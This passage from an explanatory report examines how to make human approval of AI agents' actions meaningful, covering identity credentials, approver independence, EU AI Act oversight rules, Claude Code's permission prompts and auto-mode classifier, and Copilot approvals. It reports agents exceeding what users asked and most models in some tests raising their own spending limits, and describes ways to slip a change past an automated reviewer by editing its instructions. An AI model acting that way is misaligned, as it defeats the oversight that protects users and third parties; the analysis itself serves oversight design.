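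A developer can improve on the default by building the action string from a hash of the tool's input, which the guide mentions as an option. But in the example, that input is the agent's own summary, so the hash would lock in the wording even if the summary is false. The example also relies on instructing the language model to ask for approval before booking, so a bank would still have to refuse any transfer without a matching proof.

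World's app does somewhat better than this package because a service can register a description of an action with World, and the app will display that instead of text from the agent. But each description belongs to a type of action, so a bank would need a new registration for every combination of payee and amount. The user normally confirms with a tap, which software can imitate. The app can also compare a live selfie with the picture on file, but the requesting software can leave this check out, and the proof doesn't show whether it took place.

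Breckenridge and colleagues also looked at World's plans. An unreleased revision of the package replaces the proof with an ordinary World ID login, which still does not reliably show the person the action. A more promising draft specification would have the phone's secure hardware sign a statement about whether a biometric check took place. If services required this statement, along with the existing evidence that the app is genuine, the app would meet the conditions for a trusted device for registered actions.

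Even then, the package would not test whether the approver and the operator are different people. In the flight example, the user who instructs the agent also approves the booking. That is enough for someone's own ticket but not for the tenants' deposits, because the owner could pass an iris scan as easily as the bookkeeper could.

The package's privacy protections also make it hard to compare the operator with the approver. The new World ID uses each nullifier only once, which prevents websites from matching up a person's activity, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. The package is also designed to take a new action string for every verification. Two approvals by the same person would therefore probably carry unrelated pseudonyms, so a bank could not tell that one person gave both. A developer might be able to give the operator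 and the approver the same string for a single transfer and compare the results, but that would violate the guide's instruction to use each string only once.

### Anonymous approval compared with legal names

Hiding the approver's identity from the bank has little value in the case of the tenants' deposits. The bank normally knows who may move money from an account, and it may need to find the approver if the money disappears. A pseudonym is little help in finding them. It lets a service suspend someone who breaks its rules and recognise them if they try to return, but losing access to one bank is a small penalty for someone who has taken 40,000 dollars. Someone harmed by an agent may also want to sue the person behind it, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential alone does not identify that person.

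The bank could also tell the tenants only that two different people approved the transfer, and disclose the approvers' names if a court asked. The tenants would have to trust the bank, but they already trust it with their deposits.

Anonymous approval is more useful when a name could put the approver in danger. Someone who reviews code for an anti-censorship tool might be arrested if the project published its reviewers' names. Outsiders could also threaten or bribe an approver if they knew whose consent an agent needed. In these cases, the project's users may need only proof that a second person approved, and the reviewer may reasonably not want even the code host to hold a passport scan.

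Even if people can use a credential anonymously, its issuer has to collect enough information to recognise anyone who tries to enrol twice. World's strongest check uses an iris scan, and people cannot change their irises after a leak as they can change a password. Adler and colleagues report that many privacy and civil liberties groups object to biometric systems, and that outsiders find it hard to confirm that scanning devices have no backdoors. World has published the designs of its scanner, the Orb, which helps but does not prove that a particular Orb follows them. Issuers can reduce the risk by encrypting what they keep, or avoid it by relying on documents instead of biometrics.

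Adler and colleagues cite investigations of World in several countries by August 2024, along with government restrictions on its data collection, some of which the authorities later lifted. These actions concerned how World collected data from the public, not how anyone used its credentials to approve an agent's actions. Still, a service that relies on a single issuer could not add new approvers wherever that issuer was banned from enrolling people.

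About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, so they cannot get a credential from an issuer that requires one. Biometric systems can reach nearly everyone in principle, but they may make more mistakes with some groups than others. World accepts identity documents as well as iris scans, but Breckenridge and colleagues found that as of October 2026 only people from 17 countries could use a document. Everyone else would have to find an Orb to complete an approval step that required a World ID at this level.

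Requiring legal identification excludes many of the same people, so exclusion does not clearly favour either approach. A bank that checks names can make exceptions, such as accepting other evidence from a bookkeeper it has known for years. With a personhood credential, the issuer makes that decision, and the bank cannot override it without weakening the limit of one credential per person.

The law may restrict demands for both government identification and personhood credentials. India's Supreme Court ruled that banks cannot make customers provide details from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, to open an account. Adler and colleagues leave open whether services that may not demand government identification should also be barred from demanding a government-issued personhood credential.

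## Fourth view: judge independence by who appoints, pays and instructs the approver

An approver can pass every check in the first three views and still do what the operator says. If the owner tells the real bookkeeper to approve the 40,000-dollar transfer, and the bookkeeper cannot afford to lose the job, the tenants are barely safer than if the owner had approved it alone.

Supporters of the fourth view therefore want the bank to examine the relationship between the two people as well as their credentials. The bank would have to look at contracts and payments, and perhaps talk to the people involved, to learn what happens to the bookkeeper after a refusal.

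### Independence in auditing, engineering and political theory

Accountants have long had to deal with companies paying for their own audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) write in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that the profession's codes treat independence as a matter of people and money. Auditors must be free of interests and relationships that could compromise their work. Under the codes, an auditor is either independent or not, which Ghanem and Al-Bander consider too crude a test for AI agents.

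IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence from the developers. Sion and April (2026) explain these distinctions in *Who Verifies the Builder?* and adapt them to AI agents that write programs. For technical independence, the verifier must not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. For managerial independence, the builder's own process must not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier. In place of financial independence, they ask that the verifier gain nothing from the builder's success.

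Managerial independence is easy to overlook in an approval step. Suppose the bank accepts consent from any one of three approvers, and the owner's software routes each request to one of them. The owner could send every questionable transfer to the approver who never refuses, or try a second approver after the first says no. To prevent this, the bank would have to assign the requests itself and treat one refusal as final for that transfer. It would also need some control over removals from the list, because an owner who can remove approvers can influence all of them.

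Sion and April also tested technical independence. They planted 46 faults in three small services and compared the tests written by the builder with those written by a verifier that started afresh. The fresh verifier caught more faults, but using a model from another company didn't improve the result. The builder and verifier were both language models, so the finding may not carry over to people. Still, it suggests that an approver should see the original invoice and not only the agent's explanation of it.

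Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, reaches similar advice from democratic theory. Democracies don't assume that officials are honest and able. They hold elections at fixed intervals, divide powers and let courts review decisions, and these precautions give citizens a reason to trust the system. Laux proposes designing human oversight of AI in the same spirit, with six principles:

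- Institutions should justify the oversight they choose, ideally with evidence that it works.
- Auditors should serve limited terms.
- Several people should decide together, as on a jury, in case one of them is corrupt.
- No oversight body should hold too much power.
- People should be able to challenge decisions and hold overseers to account.
- The public should be able to see how oversight works, including whether a human is really involved.

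Laux wrote mainly about public bodies and did not test the principles in practice. Still, the principles point to a weakness in the property company's arrangement, which protects the tenants only if the bookkeeper is willing to risk their own job.

### Mapping who controls the approver

Ghanem and Al-Bander turn the question of control into a procedure. They designed it for audits of AI agents and for audits that agents carry out, not for approvals. The auditor draws a map showing who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each party. An outsider can check the map against contracts, payment records and declarations of conflicts of interest. The map then gives a grade for control of the auditor:

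- **Grade 0:** The agent or its operators review their own work.
- **Grade 1:** A second team reviews it, but within the same organisation and under the same management.
- **Grade 2:** The organisation hires and pays a separate one to do the review.
- **Grade 3:** A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the reviewer, who has an enforceable right to see what the review requires.

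The same map works for approvers with little change. Here is how it might look for four people who could approve the property company's transfers:

| Approver | Who appoints and pays them? | Who provides their device and account? | Who can instruct them? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | The owner | The owner | The owner | 0 |
| The bookkeeper | The owner | The owner | The owner | 1 |
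| An outside accountant hired by the owner | The owner | The accountant's firm | The accountant's firm | 2 |
| An accountant chosen by a tenants' association, with access to the deposit records | The association | The accountant's firm | The association | 3 |

The bookkeeper gets a higher grade than the owner, even though the row lists the owner as the person who appoints, pays and instructs the bookkeeper, because a second person may still object or tell someone later. But little prevents the owner from controlling the bookkeeper's decision.

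Laux distinguishes people who influence a decision before it takes effect from those who review it afterwards, and notes that their incentives may differ. An auditor reports a problem after the payment has gone out, but an approver who objects holds up the payment while the owner waits, and the owner knows immediately whom to blame. The map should therefore also show who can punish an approver for refusing.

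A simple calculation shows how much fear of punishment can weaken oversight. In a numerical model, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that a reviewer who finds a problem will report it 60% of the time at grade 1, 90% at grade 2 and always at grade 3. They chose these figures for illustration and did not measure them. If the bookkeeper spots 95% of bad transfers but refuses only 60% of those, the bank stops 57% of the bad transfers. Spotting every bad transfer would raise this only to 60%. An outside accountant who also spots 95% but refuses 90% of those would stop about 86%.

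### The weakest link sets the grade

Control is one of three things that Ghanem and Al-Bander grade from 0 to 3. Another is how many technical components the auditor shares with the system under review, such as the same AI model, because a shared component can make both miss the same fault. The third is how well the evidence resists tampering. The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

g = min(control, separation of components, evidence).

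The overall grade is the lowest of the individual grades because a single weakness is enough for someone to obtain a false approval. A reviewer under the operator's control can sign anything, and an honest reviewer can be wrong if the records are false. If a regulator appoints an auditor who runs the agent's own model on the agent's own account of events, the overall grade is 0.

A human approver shares no software with the agent, but the second grade still matters if the outside accountant pastes each request into an AI assistant and follows its advice. If the assistant uses the same model as the agent, a trick that fools one may well fool the other.

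The same reasoning applies within the map of control. Suppose the tenants' association appoints and pays the accountant, but the owner's other businesses provide half of the accountant's income. The owner can put pressure on the accountant through that one connection, even if the rest of the map raises no concerns.

Using the minimum grade is cautious, but it can rank two audits in the wrong order. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared it with simple averaging across all 64 combinations of grades. Relative to their model, averaging overrated the audit in 92% of cases and the minimum in 27%. An in-house team with a different AI model and the best evidence gets an overall grade of 1, while an arrangement with grade 2 on everything gets a 2. Yet in their model, the in-house team catches 51.6% of faults of the kind it handles worst, and the other arrangement catches 45.8%.

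An outside firm that uses the agent's own model does much worse, at 8.9%. All these percentages follow from assumed inputs, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against treating them as real detection rates. They still suggest that a bank should look at all three grades, not just the lowest, because paying for an outside accountant may achieve little if the accountant sees only what the agent chooses to show.

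### Five approvers can count as fewer than two

Adding approvers is a common way to make an approval step safer, but it helps less when the approvers tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics to estimate how much less.

Let n be the number of approvers, p the chance that any one of them misses a bad transfer, and ρ the correlation between the misses of any two. A correlation of 0 means that one person's miss says nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always miss the same transfers. The formula comes from comparing two groups:

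1. Across many bad transfers, the share of the n approvers who miss varies. Its variance is p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].
2. For a group of m approvers whose misses are unrelated, the variance is p(1 − p)/m.
3. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent approvers:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, five approvers count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5/3, or about 1.7, and ten count as about 1.8. As the group grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of approvers can count as more than two.

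The formula assumes that all approvers have the same chance of missing a bad transfer and that every pair has the same correlation. Four employees and an outsider don't fit this assumption. The bank also needs a value for ρ, and would have trouble measuring one for its customers' approvers. For AI systems, Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges, from seven families of models, were worth only about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44.

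Even a correct value of ρ does not determine how often everyone misses the same transfer. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe two models in which each reviewer misses 10% of faults and any two reviewers have that same correlation. All nine reviewers miss a fault 4.64% of the time in one model and 0.94% of the time in the other. The models differ in whether they include faults that no one in the group can catch.

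The correlation can also depend on why a transfer is bad. Five employees may be fairly good at catching one another's oversights when an invoice contains a typing error, but if their employer orders all five to approve, the correlation is close to 1 and they count as one approver. A correlation averaged over ordinary mistakes would hide this, so the bank also has to count how many separate people or organisations control the approvers.

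### Ronin and Multichain

Two cryptocurrency thefts show how a few parties can control many signers without the list of signers revealing it. Neither theft involved an AI agent, and the signers were computers, not people reading requests. But both systems relied on no single party being able to release customers' money.

The Ronin bridge moved funds between the blockchain of the game *Axie Infinity* and Ethereum. It had nine validators, and any five could sign a withdrawal. By its own account, Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation of people involved in the game. In November 2021, the DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could therefore produce all five signatures. In March 2022, thieves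 took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollars in another digital currency, more than 600 million dollars in total.

A withdrawal formally required at least two organisations, but in practice one was enough. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five signatures to eight. Since it had four validators of its own, it would then need at least four outside signatures, provided that none of the outside validators had also lent it their signing power.

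Multichain, another bridge, split its signing keys among several nodes so that no one node could move money. In July 2023, more than $125 million left the bridge in withdrawals the team could not explain. The team then announced that the node servers had been running under the personal cloud account of its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, whom Chinese police had detained in May, and that the rest of the team could not get into them. If this is true, nodes that were designed to be separate all depended on one person's account.

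The map of control would have shown both problems if the people drawing it had known the facts, whereas a count of signatures would not. The important entries were who could instruct the fifth validator at Ronin and who hosted the nodes at Multichain.

### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk AI system, meaning whoever uses it in their work, to assign people to oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires these people to have competence, training, authority and support. It leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources for the task, and doesn't require the overseers to be independent of the deployer.

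The word "authority" provides some protection. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can override an output or stop the system. An overseer with that power can refuse, but neither article prevents the deployer from punishing the overseer for it.

The Act requires two people only for checking matches from remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, paragraph 5, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if applying it there would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

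These two people need not be independent of the deployer. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces the Act's explanatory text, which allows both to come from one organisation and one of them to operate or use the system. Under the same text, the checks should not cause unnecessary delay, and automatic log entries may be enough to record them. Recitals guide how courts read a law but do not create duties. On this reading, a manager and someone who reports to them would satisfy the rule, which corresponds to grade 1 for control.

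Laux points out that the Commission's original proposal never explained why biometric systems need two people. One possible purpose is to guard against a single overseer with bad incentives. If the purpose were better judgement, Laux argues, the law should require at least three people, because two are almost always too few to benefit from pooling their opinions. Recital 73 weakens the protection against bad incentives by allowing both people to have the same boss.

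The Act does bring in outsiders elsewhere. Before some high-risk systems go on sale, a notified body (an organisation authorised to assess them) may check them instead of the provider. Ghanem and Al-Bander give this grade 3 for control. However, Laux notes that developers can choose their auditor, who may want to keep their business. That sounds closer to grade 2, and shows how much a grade can depend on who appoints the auditor.

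These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, the National Law Review reported. The new date for systems in listed fields, including biometrics, is 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

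An agent that pays a small company's bills would probably fall outside the high-risk category. An agent that adjusts pumps at a water plant might fall inside it, because critical infrastructure is one of the listed fields. Even then, the plant would need competent overseers but not a second approver, let alone an independent one.

### Public descriptions rarely show an independent check

A bank wanting to go further than the law would often struggle to find out who checks an agent's work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 public documents about systems that act on a user's behalf. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. The review looked for an independent validator, a person or program that checks the agent's work separately from the part of the system that did it.

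Only four of the 63 documents clearly showed one. Another 36 did so partially, 20 were unclear, two showed that it was absent, and the question did not apply to the remaining document. By contrast, 40 clearly described the tools an agent could use. Many mentioned reviewers, critics or guardrails, but few explained what evidence the checker received or whether it could stop the action.

The review measures what the documents disclose, and the systems may have undocumented checks. Shi and DiFranzo chose detailed documents rather than a random sample, and one person did the main coding, so the figures don't estimate how common independent checks are.

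Their definition of independence is also weaker than the one the tenants need. A validator could qualify by being separate from the component that acted, or by using meaningfully different evidence, even if it was not separate from the operator. The bookkeeper could meet this definition while taking orders from the owner, so even the four clear cases may not involve anyone who could safely refuse.

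### Cost, delay and expertise

A company with two employees can't afford to hire an outside accountant to approve every plumber's bill, so the bank could require an outside approver only for transfers from the deposits. Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly vary their provisional thresholds by risk, with grade 1 for low-risk systems, grade 2 for high-risk ones and grade 3 for safety-critical control.

They also concede that almost no reviewers reach grade 3, so someone would have to create the role and pay for it. The owner could still fund it, for instance through a fee that the bank charges on every account holding deposits. But the owner must not be able to choose the approver or withhold the fee after a refusal.

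Delay is harder to deal with. If the accountant is away when a tenant who has moved out is owed a deposit, the check meant to protect tenants delays that tenant's repayment. A rota of approvers would help, as long as the bank draws it up. In an emergency at a water plant, staff could act at once and have an outsider review the decision afterwards. Later review is a poor substitute for prior approval when nobody can reverse the action, as is often the case with payments.

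An outsider may also know too little to judge. The bookkeeper knows which flats are empty and whether the plumber came, while the accountant may see only a plausible invoice. Laux acknowledges a similar conflict for auditors. Rotating them makes it harder for a client to win them over, but each new auditor has to learn the systems from scratch. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

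For the deposits, the bank could have the bookkeeper confirm that the tenant has left and the amount is right, and have the accountant confirm that the money is going to that tenant. The accountant's check is narrow enough for an outsider to do using the lease and the tenant's bank details. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that a high grade on a badly designed audit "buys only well-attested irrelevance", and an independent approver similarly adds little without a specific check like this one to make.

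### Hidden ties and the limits of proof

The map of control shows only the relationships that somebody has disclosed or discovered. The accountant may be an old friend of the owner, owe the owner money or hope for a job. People who run public tenders face the same problem with bidders who secretly cooperate. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) collects remedies used in tendering. Some projects pay an outside monitor to sit in on meetings and watch for side deals, and some agencies rotate staff before they grow too close to the companies they deal with.

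Other tenders require each firm to sign a statement that it set its bid without consulting competitors. The statement doesn't stop firms from consulting each other, but it makes a dishonest firm easier to prosecute. The bank could ask approvers for a similar declaration about the owner.

The bank could also reward disclosure. Idowu and colleagues report that the company that revealed a European price-fixing cartel of truck makers avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. An approver under pressure might speak up if the bank promised not to punish them for earlier approvals and helped protect their job. This would work less well on an approver who was happy with the arrangement.

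All these measures make a hidden tie riskier or easier to find, but none can prove that there isn't one. The bank can show that the accountant isn't independent by finding a single secret payment from the owner, but to prove independence it would have to rule out every payment, friendship, debt and threat, including those it hasn't thought of.

Repeated checks can still make a hidden tie less likely. Let t be the bank's initial estimate that one exists, and d the chance that a search finds it if it does. After k searches that find nothing, the estimate is

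P(tie | k clean searches) = t(1 − d)^k / (t(1 − d)^k + 1 − t).

Suppose the bank starts with an estimate of 10% and each search would find half of all ties. One clean search lowers the estimate to about 5%, and three lower it to about 1.4%, but no number of clean searches lowers it to zero. The calculation assumes that each search has an independent chance of finding the tie. If all three examine bank statements and the tie is a childhood friendship, d is 0 for that tie and the clean searches are no evidence against it.

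The approver's record doesn't help much either. An accountant who has approved 200 transfers without a refusal may be under the owner's control, or may have received 200 proper requests. The bank could test the accountant's attention by sending a false request, but an accountant who refuses a stranger's bad transfer might still approve the owner's.

Approvers with no ties to each other can also make the same mistake. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a 1986 experiment in which programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Similarly, two honest accountants who have never met may overlook the same trick because neither was taught to look for it.

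The bank cannot prove independence, so it has to decide what to assume when information is missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the grade for shared components at 1 if a company will not disclose which components it uses, on the principle that "unknown is not independent". If the bank applied this principle to people, it would treat an approver as the owner's employee until someone showed who appoints and pays them.

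An approver's independence can also change over time. If the bank learns in June that the accountant joined the owner's family business in March, it has to re-examine every transfer since March, even though the right person read and signed each one.

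## Fifth view: rely less on human approval

The first four views are about making sure that the right person gives an approval. Supporters of the fifth view doubt this is worth so much effort, because the right person may agree to almost anything. They would rely more on limits to what the agent can do and on checks that don't depend on a person's attention.

The earlier calculation about false enrolments shows why. Eliminating false enrolments cut the chance that a bad transfer goes through from 14.5% to 5%, but only because genuine approvers were assumed to approve 5% of bad transfers. In a 2026 test of people approving a coding agent's requests, 86.4% approved a dangerous one. If genuine approvers approve bad transfers at that rate, the chance is 87.8%, and perfect identity checks lower it only to 86.4%.

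### Oversight that makes a faulty system look safe

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision instead of fixing the algorithm. Green argues that such policies give a false sense of security and let agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility.

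The blame may then fall on whoever was nominally in charge. Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

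Better identity checks could make this worse. Suppose the property company's bookkeeper has to approve 60 payments a day, and one of them is based on an invoice that the agent misread. A fingerprint and a signature over the exact amount let the company prove that the bookkeeper approved the mistake, but they don't show that 60 invoices were too many for anyone to read properly in the time available.

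Green's argument applies only partly to payments. Government algorithms often make predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and an official can't look up the right answer. A bookkeeper can at least compare a payment with the invoice. Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could go ahead. A bank could produce such evidence by sending its approvers some false transfers and measuring how many they refuse.

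### How people answer Claude Code's prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. Anthropic doesn't report how many users or prompts either figure covers, so the difference may not be a trend.

A high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, since most of the requests may be harmless. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous, and users also refuse 2% of the harmless ones because they want something done differently. A user who catches every dangerous request will approve 97% of all requests, and a user who catches none will approve 98%, so the approval rate is almost useless for telling them apart.

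Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

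The testers had less reason to be careful than most approvers. They weren't working on their own projects, and they knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They may have assumed the test environment held nothing worth protecting. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing the prompts. So 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share of bad transfers a bookkeeper would catch. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were just as low at the start. However, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

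Many users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Some of these users may have been working on a machine where mistakes did not matter.

People respond differently when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Many of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a danger the user spotted, but they suggest that people read a request more closely when it is rare and describes something they care about.

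Shi and DiFranzo draw a similar conclusion from earlier research. Constant approval requests lead to habit and fatigue, so they would save people's attention for steps that are hard to undo, are highly uncertain or affect someone other than the user. A transfer from the tenants' deposits fits this description much better than a plumber's bill. Of the 63 public documents they reviewed, only six clearly showed where an agent stops for such a check.

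### Limits that need nobody's attention

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do in the first place. GitHub's Copilot can add code to only one branch (a separate copy of the project), and GitHub restricts its credentials and internet access. If Copilot writes harmful code, it normally stays in that branch until someone merges it.

A spending limit caps the damage in a similar way. If the property company's agent can pay out at most 1,000 dollars a day and the owner checks the account every week, an error can cost at most 7,000 dollars before the owner sees it, even if everyone approves without reading. The bank has to enforce the limit, because an agent may be able to raise a limit it has access to, as most of the models in the Circle tests did.

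The bank could protect the deposits with a tighter rule that allows payments from that account only to the bank details in each tenant's lease, and only up to the amount that the tenant paid in. A transfer of 40,000 dollars to a stranger would then fail automatically.

Other protections make mistakes reversible. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without a check, partly because developers can review the edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions. A bank could hold large transfers for two days and notify the tenants. This works less well for actions such as sending a message, which Shi and DiFranzo point out stays public, while an agent's code changes can be undone. Only two of their 63 documents clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and only one described how an affected person could challenge it.

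Someone also has to be able to change the limits. If the owner alone can add a payee to the bank's list, the owner can still steal the deposits by adding a payee first. Adding a payee therefore needs consent from someone else, and the bank again has to establish who that person is and whether they can refuse. But there may be only a few such changes a year, so the bank can require a branch visit for each, and the approver has more reason to read the request.

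### An automated check in place of the user

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A language model now decides on most of the actions that used to require the user's permission. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. So do edits inside the project.
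2. A fast filter examines riskier actions, such as shell commands, and gives a yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags an action, the model considers it again at greater length and makes the final decision.
4. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

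The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

The check did far better than the testers. Anthropic reports that it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands they had seen. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised that share only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they refused just six of the 116 commands that the check let through.

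Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

An earlier test was less favourable. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse than manual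 approval for someone who reads every request carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Auto mode is meant to protect the user from the agent, so it mostly checks whether an action matches what the user wanted. That is the wrong check for protecting the tenants' deposits, because the user is the owner, who wants the transfer. Users can also change which destinations count as trusted and which actions the check blocks. An automated reviewer could protect the tenants only if the bank, or someone else outside the company, ran it and wrote its rules.

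### When Copilot's approval counts

In September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced that Copilot, which could already comment on pull requests, can approve them if administrators enable it. GitHub treats Copilot's approval like a teammate's, so it counts toward the number of approvals a project requires.

The feature is off by default and in public preview, so the details may change. Administrators can enable it for an organisation or a single project, and enterprise administrators can keep it off everywhere. A project's administrators can choose which files it covers, for example letting Copilot approve changes to documentation but not to password-checking code. If someone adds code after Copilot has approved a change, GitHub cancels the approval, which is good protection against swapping in a different change.

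Suppose a project requires one approval and Ana writes a change herself. She can't approve her own work, but Copilot can, and she can then merge it without a second person having looked at the code.

If Ana asks Copilot to write the change, GitHub does not count her approval and requires another reviewer's. Copilot can review the code, because in August GitHub (2026) extended full reviews to pull requests from Copilot's coding agent. But GitHub does not say whether Copilot can be the other reviewer, either in its announcement of the new approvals or in its guides to reviewing.

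In its guide to the coding agent's risks, GitHub says that a human must review and merge the agent's pull requests, and that the agent cannot approve any. But Copilot's reviewer is a separate feature, so the ban on approvals might not apply to it. An administrator who wants two people involved should check on a test project whether Copilot's approval counts before relying on the rule. If it does, Ana could request a change, have Copilot write and approve it, and merge it herself. Only one person would have taken part, even though GitHub's bar on the requester's approval had worked as written.

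In such a project, "approved" may mean only that GitHub's software reviewed this version of the code and marked it ready. That is good evidence of binding, but it isn't evidence that a person was present or that anyone other than the author agreed. Someone who opens the pull request can see that the reviewer was Copilot, but a program that installs every change with enough approvals may check only the total. The record could count human and automated approvals separately and name the administrator who allowed the automated ones.

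The record should also preserve Copilot's review instructions, because the project's developers write them. These instructions can tell Copilot which parts of the code need close attention and which odd-looking patterns are intentional. GitHub has Copilot read them from the branch under review so that developers can test changes to them. Someone making a risky change could therefore edit the instructions in the same pull request to describe the risky part as intentional. Administrators can reduce this risk by not letting Copilot approve changes to the instruction files.

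Even with honest instructions, Copilot may miss problems. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents warns that this is most likely in large or complex changes, and advises developers to add a careful human review. Yet the August update also removed the limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines on changes that Copilot could review. If Copilot also wrote the code, the reviewer may share the author's blind spots, as the work on correlated reviewers suggests.

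GitHub's administrators have reasons to accept these risks. Since March 2026 they have been able to let automated workflows run on Copilot's changes without a person's approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that waiting for approval slowed developers down. An automated review may be enough for a spelling correction in a help page.

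### Liability and laws that require a person

Another way to depend less on approvals would be to make the operator pay for any harm the agent causes. The operator chooses the agent, its tools and its limits, so it is usually better placed than an outsider to make the agent safer. An operator that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to make those improvements. This would also address part of Elish's concern, because the company would bear the cost rather than the bookkeeper who approved the action.

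But liability comes after the harm. Tenants who need their deposits for their next home can't wait for a court case, and the owner may have spent the money by the time they win. Liability also does little to deter an owner who plans to disappear. The bank could require insurance or a sum set aside in advance, so the tenants would at least be repaid. No payment fully makes up for poisoned drinking water, so a water plant would still need a way to stop the agent before it does harm.

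Some laws also limit how far an organisation can replace people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, with some exceptions. Canada requires a human to make the final decision in the federal government's highest-impact uses of automation, and Washington State requires meaningful human review for some government uses of facial recognition. These rules mostly concern decisions about people, so they would rarely apply to a plumber's bill or a code change and are more likely to apply when an agent refuses someone a loan or a benefit.

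Green sees a weakness in rules against "solely" automated decisions, because an organisation could avoid them by adding a person who does very little. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token human role is not enough to avoid such rules. To enforce this, a regulator would have to find out what the person read, how long they had and how often they disagreed. A log that records only "approved" does not include this information.

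## Can an approver be stopped from handing approval to someone else?

Rules that require a human decision assume that the human wants to make it, but the bookkeeper at the property company may not want to. Approving transfers is dull, and the bookkeeper might gladly leave it to the agent, or give the phone to the owner or a temporary assistant.

The five views differ on whether anyone can prevent this. Supporters of the first view think a suitable device can at least stop the agent from approving in the bookkeeper's place. The second and third views depend on each account or credential staying with the person who enrolled, which neither names nor pseudonyms can ensure. Supporters of the fourth view see little difference between a bookkeeper who hands the owner a phone and one who approves whatever the owner says. Supporters of the fifth view see the possibility of a handover as one more reason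 to rely on spending limits.

### Weak and strong guarantees

Breckenridge and colleagues distinguish two levels of protection. A *weak* guarantee holds only if the approver is honest and doesn't try to give the agent control. A *strong* guarantee also holds for a delegating approver, who tries to let the agent approve.

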